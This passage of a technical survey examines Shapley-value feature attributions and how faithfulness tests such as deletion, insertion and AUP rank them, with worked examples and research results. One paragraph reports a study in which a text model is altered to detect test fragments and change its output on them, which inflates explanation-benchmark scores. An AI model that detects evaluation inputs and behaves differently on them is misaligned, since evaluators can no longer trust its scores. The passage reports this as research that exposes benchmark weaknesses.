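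Létoffé and colleagues also quote a 2025 paper in which Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its wide use and the discoveries it has contributed to. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. This is fair, though useful results in other settings are some evidence that severe misrankings are not universal.

Switching to a fixed reference does not reliably help. With (0, 0) as the reference, x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 1, so x₂, the irrelevant feature, still ranks first. With (0, 1), the scores are −1/2 and 0, which puts x₁ first by absolute value.

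Cancellation only partly explains why x₂ outranks x₁. If we average the sizes of the contributions and ignore their signs, both features score 1/4. To rank x₁ first, we have to ask a different question, such as which feature guarantees the output or which one could change it.

### Several ways to have no importance

*Null importance* distinguishes the senses in which a feature can be unimportant. These concern the model's function, information, prediction error or causes. The table applies them to the tree, treating the tree's output as the outcome to predict and assuming that neither feature causes the other.

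| Sense of "no importance" | True of x₁? | True of x₂? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, everywhere: the output never depends on the feature | No | No |
| Functional, at this input: changing the feature alone leaves the output the same | No | Yes |
| Statistical, alone: the feature carries no information about the output | No | No |
| Statistical, given the rest: it adds no information once the other feature is known | No | No |
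| Risk-based: leaving it out does not increase the lowest achievable error | No | No |
| Causal: setting its value does not change the distribution of outputs | No | No |

Feature x₂ is unimportant only at inputs where x₁ is 1. Over all four inputs, it is the more useful predictor of the output. The lowest achievable mean squared error is 1/2 without x₂, compared with 5/16 without x₁. There is therefore good reason to rank x₂ first when studying the model as a whole, but last when explaining this one output.

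The score of zero for x₁ is the average of two effects of opposite sign, and no row of the table shows an effect of zero.

*Null importance* points out the same risk in other methods that average or add signed effects, such as partial dependence, which varies one feature and averages the model's output over the others. If the output is the product of two independent features and the second has mean zero, the partial dependence of the first is flat, although the output depends on that feature almost everywhere.

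It is unclear how often contributions cancel in real applications. *Null importance* presents cancellation in causal Shapley values as a possibility and reports no evidence that it is frequent. Analysts can check for cancellation by reporting the range of a feature's marginal contributions alongside their average. For x₁ in the tree, the range would be −1/4 to 1/4, while a feature that never affects the output would have a range of 0 to 0.

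## How a ranking of features is tested

The range of each feature's contributions doesn't settle whether x₁ should rank above x₂ in the tree. To call a ranking wrong, we need a standard that doesn't come from the score itself. For example, checking that the scores add up to the required total doesn't test Shapley values because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods with the efficiency property pass this check trivially.

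*RISE* (2018), which proposed two of the most common tests for image classifiers, argues that people cannot judge whether an explanation captures the true cause of a model's decision. An explanation may look sensible to them while the model relies on something else. The usual tests therefore change the input's features in ranked order and record how the output changes.

### Removing features and putting them back

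A deletion test has four steps:

- Rank the features from highest to lowest score.
- Replace the top feature with its baseline value and record the output.
- Replace the second feature as well, record the output again, and continue until every feature is missing.
- Add up the recorded outputs.

A deletion test removes features in ranked order and adds up the model's output after each removal, a total usually called the area under the deletion curve. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a lower total is better. An insertion test starts with every feature missing and restores them in ranked order, and a higher total is better.

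In the earlier model, 10 max(x₁, x₂) + 3z, every feature is 1 and missing features are set to 0. The Shapley values are 5 for each of the copies, x₁ and x₂, and 3 for z, so both copies rank above z. With leave-one-out scores, z ranks first because it scores 3 and the copies each score 0.

| Order | Outputs during deletion | Total | Outputs during insertion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, z (Shapley) | 13, 3, 0 | 16 | 10, 10, 13 | 33 |
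| z, x₁, x₂ (leave-one-out) | 10, 10, 0 | 20 | 3, 13, 13 | 29 |
| x₁, z, x₂ | 13, 10, 0 | 23 | 10, 13, 13 | 36 |

The Shapley ranking does best on deletion, but the order x₁, z, x₂ does best on insertion and worst on deletion. During insertion, one copy supplies the full 10 and the second adds nothing, so z is more useful as the second choice. The output stays high during deletion until both copies are gone, so removing x₂ last gives a poor result. No method that gives identical features identical scores can produce the order x₁, z, x₂, because z's score would have to fall between two equal scores.

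*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. In this example, the differences are 17, 9 and 13, so the Shapley ranking does best. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it begins with the real image, while insertion begins with an arbitrary one, such as a black square. It also reports that insertion favours explanations that spread their scores over more of the image. The paper's reason for preferring deletion is sound, although the attribution method it proposes does best on that test.

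### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AUP

Tests for text often use a fixed number of top-ranked words instead of the whole order. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the text that supports each answer, popularized two such measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − output without the top k features

sufficiency = f(x) − output with only the top k features

Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. In the max model with k = 1, a ranking that starts with x₁ has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 3. A ranking that starts with z has a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of 10, so it is better on the first measure and worse on the second. *ERASER* describes measuring faithfulness as a problem that needs more research.

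Log-odds change is another way to record the effect of removing top-ranked features from a classifier's input. The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)]. A drop from 0.99 to 0.90 and a drop from 0.55 to 0.46 both lower the probability by 0.09, but the first lowers the log-odds by 2.4 and the second by only 0.36. The measure therefore gives more weight to changes near certainty. Some papers on text use the same name for the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities before and after removal, which can give different values.

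Kwon and Zou call their sum of remaining gaps the area under the prediction recovery error curve, or AUP. They rank the features by absolute score, largest first:

AUP = sum over k = 1, …, n of | f(x) − v(top k features) |

A lower AUP is better, and v uses a conditional baseline. AUP resembles insertion, but its absolute value makes an expected output above f(x) count as an error, just like one below it.

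This difference matters for the regression tree in which x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1 but scores zero. The tree's expected output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, and 5/4 when only x₂ is known.

| Test | x₁ first | x₂ first (Shapley) | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, lower is better | 5/4 + 3/4 = 2 | 1 + 3/4 = 7/4 | x₂ first |
| Insertion, higher is better | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5/4 + 1 = 9/4 | x₂ first |
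| AUP, lower is better | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1/4 + 0 = 1/4 | x₁ first |

Deletion and insertion both support the Shapley ranking, even though x₂ cannot affect the output at this input. AUP supports the opposite ranking because x₁ recovers the output exactly, while x₂ alone gives an estimate that is too high. Kwon and Zou rely on AUP when they argue that the Shapley value misranks features, so their conclusion is about how well features recover a prediction. Someone who wants to know which features raise the output has reason to prefer insertion.

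### The test needs a baseline too

Each of these tests has to replace a missing feature with something, so the choice of baseline matters here too. In the earlier example, the model is 10x₁ + x₂ and the input is (5.1, 4). If the test replaces features with zero, removing x₁ first gives a deletion total of 4 and removing x₂ first gives 51, so x₁ should rank first. If it replaces them with their means, 5 and 1, the totals are 105 and 103, so x₂ should rank first.

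These are the same two rankings that the Shapley values give with zero and the mean as reference values. The rankings always match for a linear model, because replacing a feature's value x with a fixed reference r lowers the output by w(x − r), where w is the feature's coefficient, and this drop is also the feature's Shapley value for that reference. The first feature removed stays missing for all n recorded outputs, the second for n − 1, and so on, so the sum of the outputs is lowest when the features are removed in order of their drops, largest first. The test therefore confirms whichever Shapley ranking uses the same reference, and cannot show which reference was right.

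Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a related result for other attribution methods. With zero replacement, they show that the best deletion order ranks features by w times x. Four methods give this order for a linear model:

- Gradient-Input, which multiplies the model's slope by the feature's value.
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up the slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.
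- Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time.
- RISE, the attribution method from the paper of that name, which averages the output over random masks.

When the test adds noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the best ranking of features depends only on the weight w. Saliency (the slope alone) and SmoothGrad (the slope averaged over noisy copies of the input) both measure w.

The proof for noise contains a sign error. Adding noise with an average of 1/2 to a feature with weight w raises the expected output by w/2, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest total. Picard and colleagues start with the largest, which gives the highest. Their broader point still holds, because replacing features with zero ranks them by w times the feature's value x, while adding noise ranks them by w alone. But their experiments replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. For a linear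 model, the average drop would then be w(x − 1/2), and neither group of methods would necessarily be best.

### Tests on ResNet50

Linear models are a special case, so Picard and colleagues also ran experiments on ResNet50, a neural network that classifies photographs. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images. They repeated the test with different baselines from a set of 11, which included zero, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a baseline that suits it.

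Insertion rankings changed much less. Picard and colleagues explained this by measuring, at each step of both tests, how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to the data. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, and a method scores well if it quickly restores enough of the picture for the network to recognize. The rankings agree because the test measures much the same thing under every baseline. That may have little to do with how the network classified the original photograph, so the agreement is a weak reason to trust insertion.

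On a vision transformer, a different kind of image model, deletion was again unstable, and insertion was somewhat less stable than on ResNet50. Picard and colleagues also tried subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, but in a comparison of 12 methods and 10 baselines on ResNet50, the ranking of methods still depended on the baseline. Earlier researchers had found this combined score more stable. Picard and colleagues say this is because the earlier tests didn't include baselines that remove much information.

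Text models also respond unpredictably to unusual inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that someone can exploit this. The attack adds a component that detects whether the model has received a whole text or a fragment from the test, and changes the output for fragments. On a dataset of medical questions, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy on complete texts, stayed at 58.2. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore reflect how a model handles fragments more than how well an explanation ranks the words.

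A test can treat methods unequally if it removes more information from words with higher scores. It then removes more of the text's information for a method that gives many words high scores than for one that gives only a few words high scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for this expected loss of information to compare methods with differently spread scores more fairly.

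### An image that is blank to the model

Picard and colleagues found that ResNet50 confidently assigned most of their baseline images to some class, even though a black or grey patch looks empty to a person. They argue that a good baseline should remove information without pushing the image far from the training data. Among the existing baselines, the ones that removed more information also produced less natural images.

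Using a generative model to fill each gap realistically doesn't avoid the trade-off. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. The test removes the snow, but the generative model puts it back because the rest of the scene is wintry. The classifier's output barely changes, even though it depends on the snow. The same problem occurred in text when BERT replaced "hot" with "hot".

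Picard and colleagues propose a baseline image that depends on the model but not on the image being explained. They use optimization to generate an image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. The strengths of its spatial frequencies are fixed to those of an average photograph, so the optimization changes only how the frequencies are arranged. If the last layer's inputs reach zero, the output depends only on that layer's fixed constants, and the image provides no evidence for any class.

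This baseline removed more information than the usual ones for the same departure from the training data. Some trade-off remains, though, and the optimization may not find the best image. Each network also needs its own blank image, so tests of two networks no longer use the same replacement. More importantly, meeting the two conditions doesn't show that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are correct, because there is still no independent record of which pixels the network used.

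### The impossibility theorem

Instead of testing rankings one by one, one can ask what a score could possibly reveal. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that the journal PNAS published in 2024, prove that many scores guarantee nothing about how the output changes near the input being explained. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

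- Completeness: this is the efficiency requirement under another name.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP with a random baseline has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be varied enough to include ones that behave in the specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. The baseline must sometimes draw values from outside that neighbourhood of the input.

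An example with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 4, and its value in the input is 1. Model A outputs x up to x = 2 and 8 − 3x after that. Model B outputs 2 − x everywhere. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 on average, so every complete method gives the feature a score of +1 in both. But a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B.

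The proof generalizes this trick by fixing any behaviour near the input, then adjusting the slope further away until the average output produces any desired score. By linearity, the same construction works for several features at once. Two features can therefore have any local effects and any two scores, so the one with the stronger local effect can rank above or below the other. Kumar and colleagues had given a single-feature example in which a positive score misleads. The theorem shows that such cases exist for every input and every score.

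"No better than random guessing" refers here to using the score to decide whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the lowest probability of a correct decision across all models where the output increases, plus the lowest across all models where it decreases, is at most 1. Ignoring the model and tossing a coin also gives a total of 1, because the coin is right with probability 1/2 in each case. The result concerns the worst case among the possible models, so it doesn't mean that people who use SHAP are wrong half the time.

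Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten neural networks and computed feature scores for 20 inputs. They varied each tested feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the true effect on the output. They then checked whether the scores could predict which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. On some tabular data, methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input, including the plain gradient, did much better, but on images every method was near chance.

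The experiments make the theorem harder to dismiss as a curiosity about contrived models, but they test specific questions about small changes. Several things remain possible:

- Scores may be informative for simpler models. In a linear model, the score and the feature's distance from its average together reveal the coefficient, unless that distance is zero.
- Training may produce models with enough structure for scores to work on a particular kind of data, although the user would need evidence of this.
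- Scores for many inputs may reveal what the scores for one input cannot, since the theorem covers only conclusions from a single input.
- Conditional-baseline SHAP may behave differently. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but leave the proof to future work.

Despite the theorem, the scores can still correctly explain why an output differs from the average, because in the example the score of +1 equals that difference for both models.

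They advise defining the question and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. To check whether the output is sensitive to a feature, a user can try random nearby values and see whether the output changes. This requires a limit on how steeply the output can change, because otherwise the samples could all miss a narrow spike. Suppose the output can change by at most as much as the feature does, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output when the feature varies by up to 5%. By their formula, five runs detect such sensitivity with a probability above 90%. Ten features that vary together require roughly 20,000 runs. Direct queries are therefore much more practical for a rejected applicant asking about one or two entries than for an analyst searching every combination of pixels.

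### Tests and the people who read rankings

A ranking can do well on a faithfulness test without being useful to anyone. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues audited eight Shapley variants and compared people's responses with the test results. They used five datasets, on maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud, each with a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model. Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts.

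Participants saw a case, the model's risk score and a bar chart of the four features with the largest absolute scores. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. The explanation variant changed at random from case to case while the rest of the screen stayed the same. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

The last three columns of the table are odds ratios. A value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation or, in the clarity column, than with the average explanation.

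| Baseline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Fixed reference, mean | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform draws from a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Random, from whole rows | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Random, each feature separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
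| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Real cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants were most confused by the variant with the best deletion result and the one with the best insertion result. The clearest variant tied for last on insertion. A case-by-case analysis also found no positive link between the test results and either clarity or confidence.

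Accuracy did not reliably improve, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but their figures don't fully support this. The increase was substantial for three variants and almost absent for uniform draws.

Their deletion test also differs from the usual one in measuring how uncertain the model becomes rather than how far its output falls. If removing a feature moves the probability of fraud from 0.9 to 0.1, the model is just as certain as before, so the test records no effect even though the prediction has reversed.

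Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such tests only for debugging and running separate studies of users. That is reasonable and agrees with the argument in *RISE* that people's reactions cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. An analyst may find a ranking confusing even though it describes the model accurately, or may find it clear and only become more confident in a wrong decision.

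## How the size of the known set changes the ranking

The eight Shapley variants that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested differ only in how they fill in missing features, and all use the same weights to average the marginal contributions. Kwon and Zou argue that these weights are themselves a cause of misranking and that other weights can rank the features better.

### An average for each size

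Take all the known sets of k features that leave out feature i, and average i's marginal contributions to them:

D(i, k) = average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all sets S of k features without i

This size-specific contribution is the average change in expected output from learning i when k other features are already known. With n features, k runs from 0, when i comes first, to n − 1, when D(i, k) is the leave-one-out score. The Shapley value is the plain mean of these n contributions. Kwon and Zou replace it with a weighted mean, in which the weights w are never negative and add up to 1:

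φ_w(i) = w(0) D(i, 0) + w(1) D(i, 1) + … + w(n − 1) D(i, n − 1)

Game theorists call scores of this form semivalues. They satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity, but not necessarily efficiency. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) point out in *Seeing Through Distractions* that the Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency.

A ranking does not need efficiency, since rescaling the scores leaves their order unchanged. But new weights do more than rescale the scores, so they need their own justification.

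The weights matter only if a feature's contribution changes with the size of the known set. In the model 10x₁ + x₂ with independent features, at the input (5.1, 4), x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 3, whether each is added first or last. Every weighting therefore ranks x₂ above x₁, and reweighting can't correct a score that is low because the feature's value is close to its average.

### Two correlated features

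Kwon and Zou start with linear models of two features and a conditional baseline. One of their models outputs 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. At the input (1, −2), the output is −0.5.

With nothing known, the expected output is 0. If only x₁ = 1 is known, the expected x₂ is 0.6, so the expected output is 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. If only x₂ = −2 is known, the expected x₁ is −1.2, so the expected output is −1.8 − 2 = −3.8.

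| Feature | Contribution when first | Contribution when last | Shapley value | Error if only this feature is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| x₂ | −3.8 | −2.6 | −3.2 | 3.3 |

Ranking the features by absolute Shapley value puts x₂ first, but ranking them to minimize AUP puts x₁ first. AUP adds up the gaps between the output and its estimate as features become known in ranked order. Here the gap is zero once both features are known, so only the choice of first feature affects AUP, and knowing x₁ leaves the smaller gap.

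The leave-one-out scores, 3.3 and −2.6, rank the features in the same order as AUP, as they do in every model with two features. The leave-one-out score of x₁ is f(x) − v(x₂), and its absolute value is the error that remains when only x₂ is known. So a feature has the larger leave-one-out score in absolute value exactly when the other feature alone gives the worse estimate. With three or more features, this identity no longer guarantees the same ranking, because the leave-one-out score compares sets of n − 1 and n features, while AUP also counts the errors when fewer than n − 1 features are known.

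The weighted ranking agrees with AUP at (1, −2) only if the contribution a feature makes when it comes first gets less than about 29% of the weight. The Shapley value gives it 50%. Efficiency is also an obstacle because it requires the two scores to add up to −0.5. An efficient method that gives x₁ a positive score must give x₂ a negative score that is larger in size, so it cannot rank x₁ first by absolute value. The leave-one-out scores can do so because they add up to 0.7.

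Ranking x₁ first gives a better AUP, but that is a weak reason to call x₁ the more influential feature. Someone who knows neither feature would estimate the output as 0 and be wrong by only 0.5. Learning x₁ alone makes the estimate five times worse, and learning x₂ alone makes it worse still. AUP leaves out the error with nothing known, and including it would not help, since it is the same for every ranking. The better AUP reflects that x₁ alone is less misleading than x₂ alone. If the question is which value pulls the expected output further from its average, x₂ is a good answer.

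In the model 1.5x₁ + x₂, AUP and the Shapley value disagree only at inputs like (1, −2), where each feature alone gives a worse estimate than no feature at all. In Kwon and Zou's other two-feature model, 0.5x₁ + x₂, they also disagree at some inputs where a single feature improves the estimate. At (1, 0.1), the error is 0.6 with neither feature known, 0.5 with only x₁ known, and 0.47 with only x₂ known. The Shapley value puts x₁ first, while AUP very narrowly puts x₂ first.

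Kwon and Zou map the inputs where the two rankings disagree and show that this region grows with the correlation. The rankings disagree when the average of the two single-feature estimates has the same sign as the output but is further from zero. At a correlation of 0.2, this happens for about 2.5% of inputs drawn from the model's own distribution for 1.5x₁ + x₂, and about 4% for 0.5x₁ + x₂. At a correlation of 0.6, the rates are about 9% and 13%.

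### A simulation with 100 features

Kwon and Zou then simulated 100 features, with the same correlation between every pair. The outcome depended directly on only the first 20, with coefficients falling from 1 to 0.81. They fitted a linear model to 10,000 rows and explained its output for 100 new inputs.

The formula for the size-specific contributions shows why size matters so much in this setting. When the correlation is 0.6 and nothing else is known, a feature's contribution is its value times

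its own coefficient + 0.6 × the sum of all the other coefficients

The true coefficients add up to 18.1. For the feature with a coefficient of 1, the multiplier is 1 + 0.6 × 17.1, or about 11.3. For a feature that the outcome doesn't depend on, it is 0.6 × 18.1, or about 10.9. When added first, the two kinds of feature have almost the same multiplier, because each mainly provides evidence about the other 99 features.

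When all the other features are known, the contribution is instead

own coefficient × (actual value − value predicted from the others)

This is zero for a feature with a coefficient of zero. Large known sets therefore separate the 20 useful features from the rest, and small ones hardly do.

The results at a correlation of 0.6 fit this explanation. WeightedSHAP, Kwon and Zou's method, chooses the weights from a list. Lower is better in both columns, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

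| Method | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 ± 0.06 | 9.23 ± 0.02 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 ± 0.08 | 6.16 ± 0.04 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 7.90 ± 0.11 |

The leave-one-out score did slightly better than the Shapley value on AUP, but it was the hardest to estimate. Errors in the second model, which estimates the conditional baseline, carry over into the scores. The leave-one-out score uses only one known set, the other 99 features, so errors about that set can't average out. The contributions are also much smaller when that many features are known. For the feature with a coefficient of 1, they shrink from roughly 11 when it comes first to roughly 0.6 when it comes last, so the same error distorts the score far more. Kwon and Zou chose a weighted mean to keep most of the information from large known sets while averaging away some of the noise.

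A different baseline would also have solved much of the problem. In a linear model with a random baseline, a feature with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing, whatever the size of the known set, and the weights make no difference. So the simulation shows a weakness of equal weights combined with a conditional baseline.

### How WeightedSHAP chooses its weights

Kwon and Zou say that WeightedSHAP chooses from 13 weightings, although their appendix lists 12. Two of the 12 use a single size, either the empty known set or the set of all the other features. The other ten come from a family with two parameters, α and β, which gives every size some weight. Setting α = β = 1 weights all sizes equally, which gives the Shapley value. A larger α favours small known sets, and a larger β favours large ones. With 100 features, the average size of the known set ranges from about 6 (α = 16, β = 1)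 to 96 (α = 1, β = 32).

For each input, the method goes through four steps:

- Estimate every feature's contribution at every size.
- Compute the features' scores under each weighting on the list.
- Rank the features by absolute score and calculate the AUP of each ranking.
- Keep the weighting with the lowest AUP.

Choosing the weights adds little computing time. On a card fraud dataset, it took 0.18 seconds, while estimating the contributions took 20.7 seconds per input.

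Because equal weights are on the list, WeightedSHAP cannot do worse than the Shapley value on the measure used to select the weights, provided both use the same estimates. Its lower AUP comes partly from selecting the weights separately for each input. Suppose weighting A has an AUP of 1 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, and weighting B has the reverse. Both average 1.5, but picking the weighting with the lower AUP for each input gives an average of 1. This may be why WeightedSHAP scores 0.77 in the simulation, about half the score of either single method.

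Choosing weights separately for each input also makes scores harder to compare between people. Income could contribute the same amount for two loan applicants at every size of the known set, yet their income scores could differ because the method weighted the sizes differently. This matters when averaging scores over a dataset or asking whether income counted for more in one case than in another, but not when ranking features within one application.

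### Tests on real data

The main tests used gradient-boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets. WeightedSHAP recovered the models' outputs from fewer features than either the Shapley value or Marginal Contribution Feature Importance, which scores a feature by its largest contribution. This result is weak evidence of an advantage over the Shapley value, because WeightedSHAP's weights were chosen to minimize the same errors.

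Kwon and Zou also measured how well the top-ranked features predicted the actual outcomes. They used mean squared error for regression and, for classification, AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates two classes. These measures were not used to choose the method's weights, so the results are better evidence. They are still not fully independent, because the test adds features in the same order and fills in the rest with the same conditional baseline.

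On a dataset about the noise of aircraft wings, WeightedSHAP reached an error of 0.53 with ten features, and the Shapley ranking never got that low. All rankings give the same prediction once every feature is known, so the complete model presumably doesn't reach 0.53 either. If so, ten features predicted the outcome better than all of them together. That may be useful for prediction, but a ranking that gives a lower error than the complete model is no longer just explaining the model's output.

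Kwon and Zou also tripled the number of features in each dataset by adding artificial ones. The wing data, for example, went from 5 features to 15. They built each new feature from the existing ones plus noise, so it was correlated with them but had no direct link to the outcome. They did this partly to imitate real data in which many correlated features are irrelevant, and they report that several of their preparation steps did not affect the main result. Still, the added features recreate the conditions of the simulation, in which large known sets have an advantage.

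Two further tests changed the measure, one by removing the highest-ranked features first and the other by replacing missing features with their means. WeightedSHAP did better in most settings, but Kwon and Zou reselected the weights for each test using a criterion that matched it. They acknowledge that no single method does best on both adding and removing features, and see WeightedSHAP's ability to adapt as an advantage. This helps an analyst who has a definite purpose and a measure that captures it, but an analyst with neither gets a different ranking for each measure and has no way to choose between them.

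Kwon and Zou's examples from handwritten digits can't settle this, because they selected images on which the two methods had very different AUPs. In one image of a nine, WeightedSHAP highlighted the last stroke, which distinguishes a nine from a zero, and SHAP did not.

Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025), in *FW-Shapley*, extended the evaluation to three image datasets. They trained a network to output weighted scores directly and measured how quickly a classifier's accuracy recovered as they restored the highest-ranked pixels. The network did 27% better on average than FastSHAP, a similar network for ordinary Shapley values, and both took 1.42 seconds for 1,000 images. This supports the claim that unequal weights can help on this kind of test. However, they could not check the network against exact weighted scores, which would take too long to compute for images, and their training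 formula only approximates those scores.

None of these tests involved people using the rankings, so they leave open whether new weights make an explanation more useful to a reader.

### The Banzhaf value

The Shapley value treats all sizes equally, but it doesn't treat all known sets equally. With 100 features, there is one empty known set and there are 99 sets of one other feature, so the empty set gets 99 times the weight of each of these. The Banzhaf value, another semivalue, weights every known set the same:

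Banzhaf value of i = average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets S without i

The Banzhaf value weights known sets as if a fair coin were tossed for each of the other features to decide whether it is known. Most sets are of middling size, so they get most of the weight. With 100 features, about 95% of the Banzhaf value's weight falls on known sets of 40 to 59 features, compared with 20% for the Shapley value. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of weights as an assumption about which sets are more likely or more relevant, and says that researchers have paid too little attention to matching the index to the task.

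The main argument for the Banzhaf value is stability. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) calculates the largest possible ratio of the error in the scores to the error in the values v(S), with each error measured as the square root of its sum of squares. With ten features, the ratio is about 3.3 for leave-one-out, 0.45 for the Shapley value and 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, the lowest of any semivalue. The Shapley value has the lowest ratio among a different class of methods, which must satisfy efficiency.

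Stable scores are easier to estimate but don't necessarily give a better ranking. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) reports a faster estimator that outperformed earlier ones on eight datasets, including at recovering the order of the features. This is evidence about how well the Banzhaf ranking can be computed, but the ranking may still be unsuitable. At the input (1, −2), the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical, because with two features there is exactly one known set of each size.

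They are also identical whenever features interact only in pairs, however many features there are. In that case, i's average contribution, D(i, k), changes by the same amount with each additional known feature, so any weighting that is symmetrical around the middle size gives the same result.

*ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to save computation. It averages only the first and last contributions, D(i, 0) and D(i, n − 1), and divides any remaining total equally among the features for which at least one of these is not zero. With 20 features, this takes 42 values of v instead of about a million. On housing data, with a random baseline, the scores and rankings closely matched exact SHAP for both neural networks and boosted trees, so the contributions at the middle sizes seem to have added little there. However, the shortcut gives a score of zero to any feature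 that matters only when some but not all of the others are known.

### A feature that helps at first and then does harm

Averaging over sizes can also give a feature the wrong sign for some purposes. Nagarajan and colleagues added a red marker to every dog image in a dataset and to some of the cat images. A classifier trained on these images can learn to treat the marker as evidence of a dog. The marker then lowers the score for "cat" in a complete picture of a cat, even if the classifier still gives the right answer. Nagarajan and colleagues call a feature with this effect a contextual distractor.

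The marker's effect may be different when most of the picture is missing. In this experiment and on natural images, the average contribution of such features fell almost in a straight line as more of the rest of the image became known. Suppose the marker's average contribution falls in a straight line from 2 with nothing else known to −1 with everything else known. Its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 0.5, so it counts as a positive feature, but its leave-one-out score is −1. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that when contributions fall in this way, putting more weight on large known sets can only lower the score.

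They prefer another solution from game theory, the least core. It looks for scores that add up to v of all the features and in which the scores of every set S add up to at least v(S), apart from a shortfall that is as small as possible. Call the smallest achievable shortfall ε. The features other than the marker must together get at least v(all except the marker) − ε, so the most that is left for the marker is:

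v(all) − v(all except the marker) + ε = its leave-one-out score + ε

If ε is 0.4, the marker's score can be at most −0.6. The least core thus keeps efficiency while limiting how far a score can rise above the leave-one-out effect. The limit is loose when ε is large. Often many sets of scores satisfy the definition, so the analyst needs another rule to choose one.

In those experiments, the Shapley value and other methods often gave distractors more credit than the least core did. This confirms that the methods differ, but whether 0.5 is too high depends on the question. It is correct as the marker's average effect over partial images, but misleading as a guide to whether removing the marker would raise the score for "cat", which two runs of the classifier can answer. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) likewise calls averaging natural when the average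 contribution is the target, but warns that it can obscure harm in the contexts that matter most.

Nagarajan and colleagues also warn against putting nearly all the weight on large known sets, because a feature may support the output when less is known. For example, the x features are redundant copies in the model 10 max(x₁, …, x₄) + 3z. A copy contributes 10 when no other feature is known, 2.5 on average when one is known, and nothing when two or more are known. Putting most of the weight on large known sets therefore ranks the copies below z, while giving the empty set more than 30% of the weight is enough to rank them above it. At (1, −2), by contrast, matching AUP required giving the empty set less than 29%.

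An analyst who can't justify one weighting can publish the contributions at each size instead. Kwon and Zou's procedure already estimates them, so this takes no extra runs of the model. For the marker, a reader would learn much more from a line falling from 2 to −1 than from a score of 0.5.

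## Replacements that carry no information about the output

Reweighting the known sets does not help when a feature scores low because of its replacement, as x₁ does in the model 10x₁ + x₂ at (5.1, 4). Some researchers have therefore looked for replacements that neither raise nor lower the output, as Picard and colleagues did with their blank image for deletion tests.

Replacing a feature with zero can give the model a strong signal or even an impossible value. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that work on physical fields, recommends the mean instead for quantities such as density and permeability, because zero is not a valid value for them. Three other proposals use the model's behaviour to find neutral replacements.

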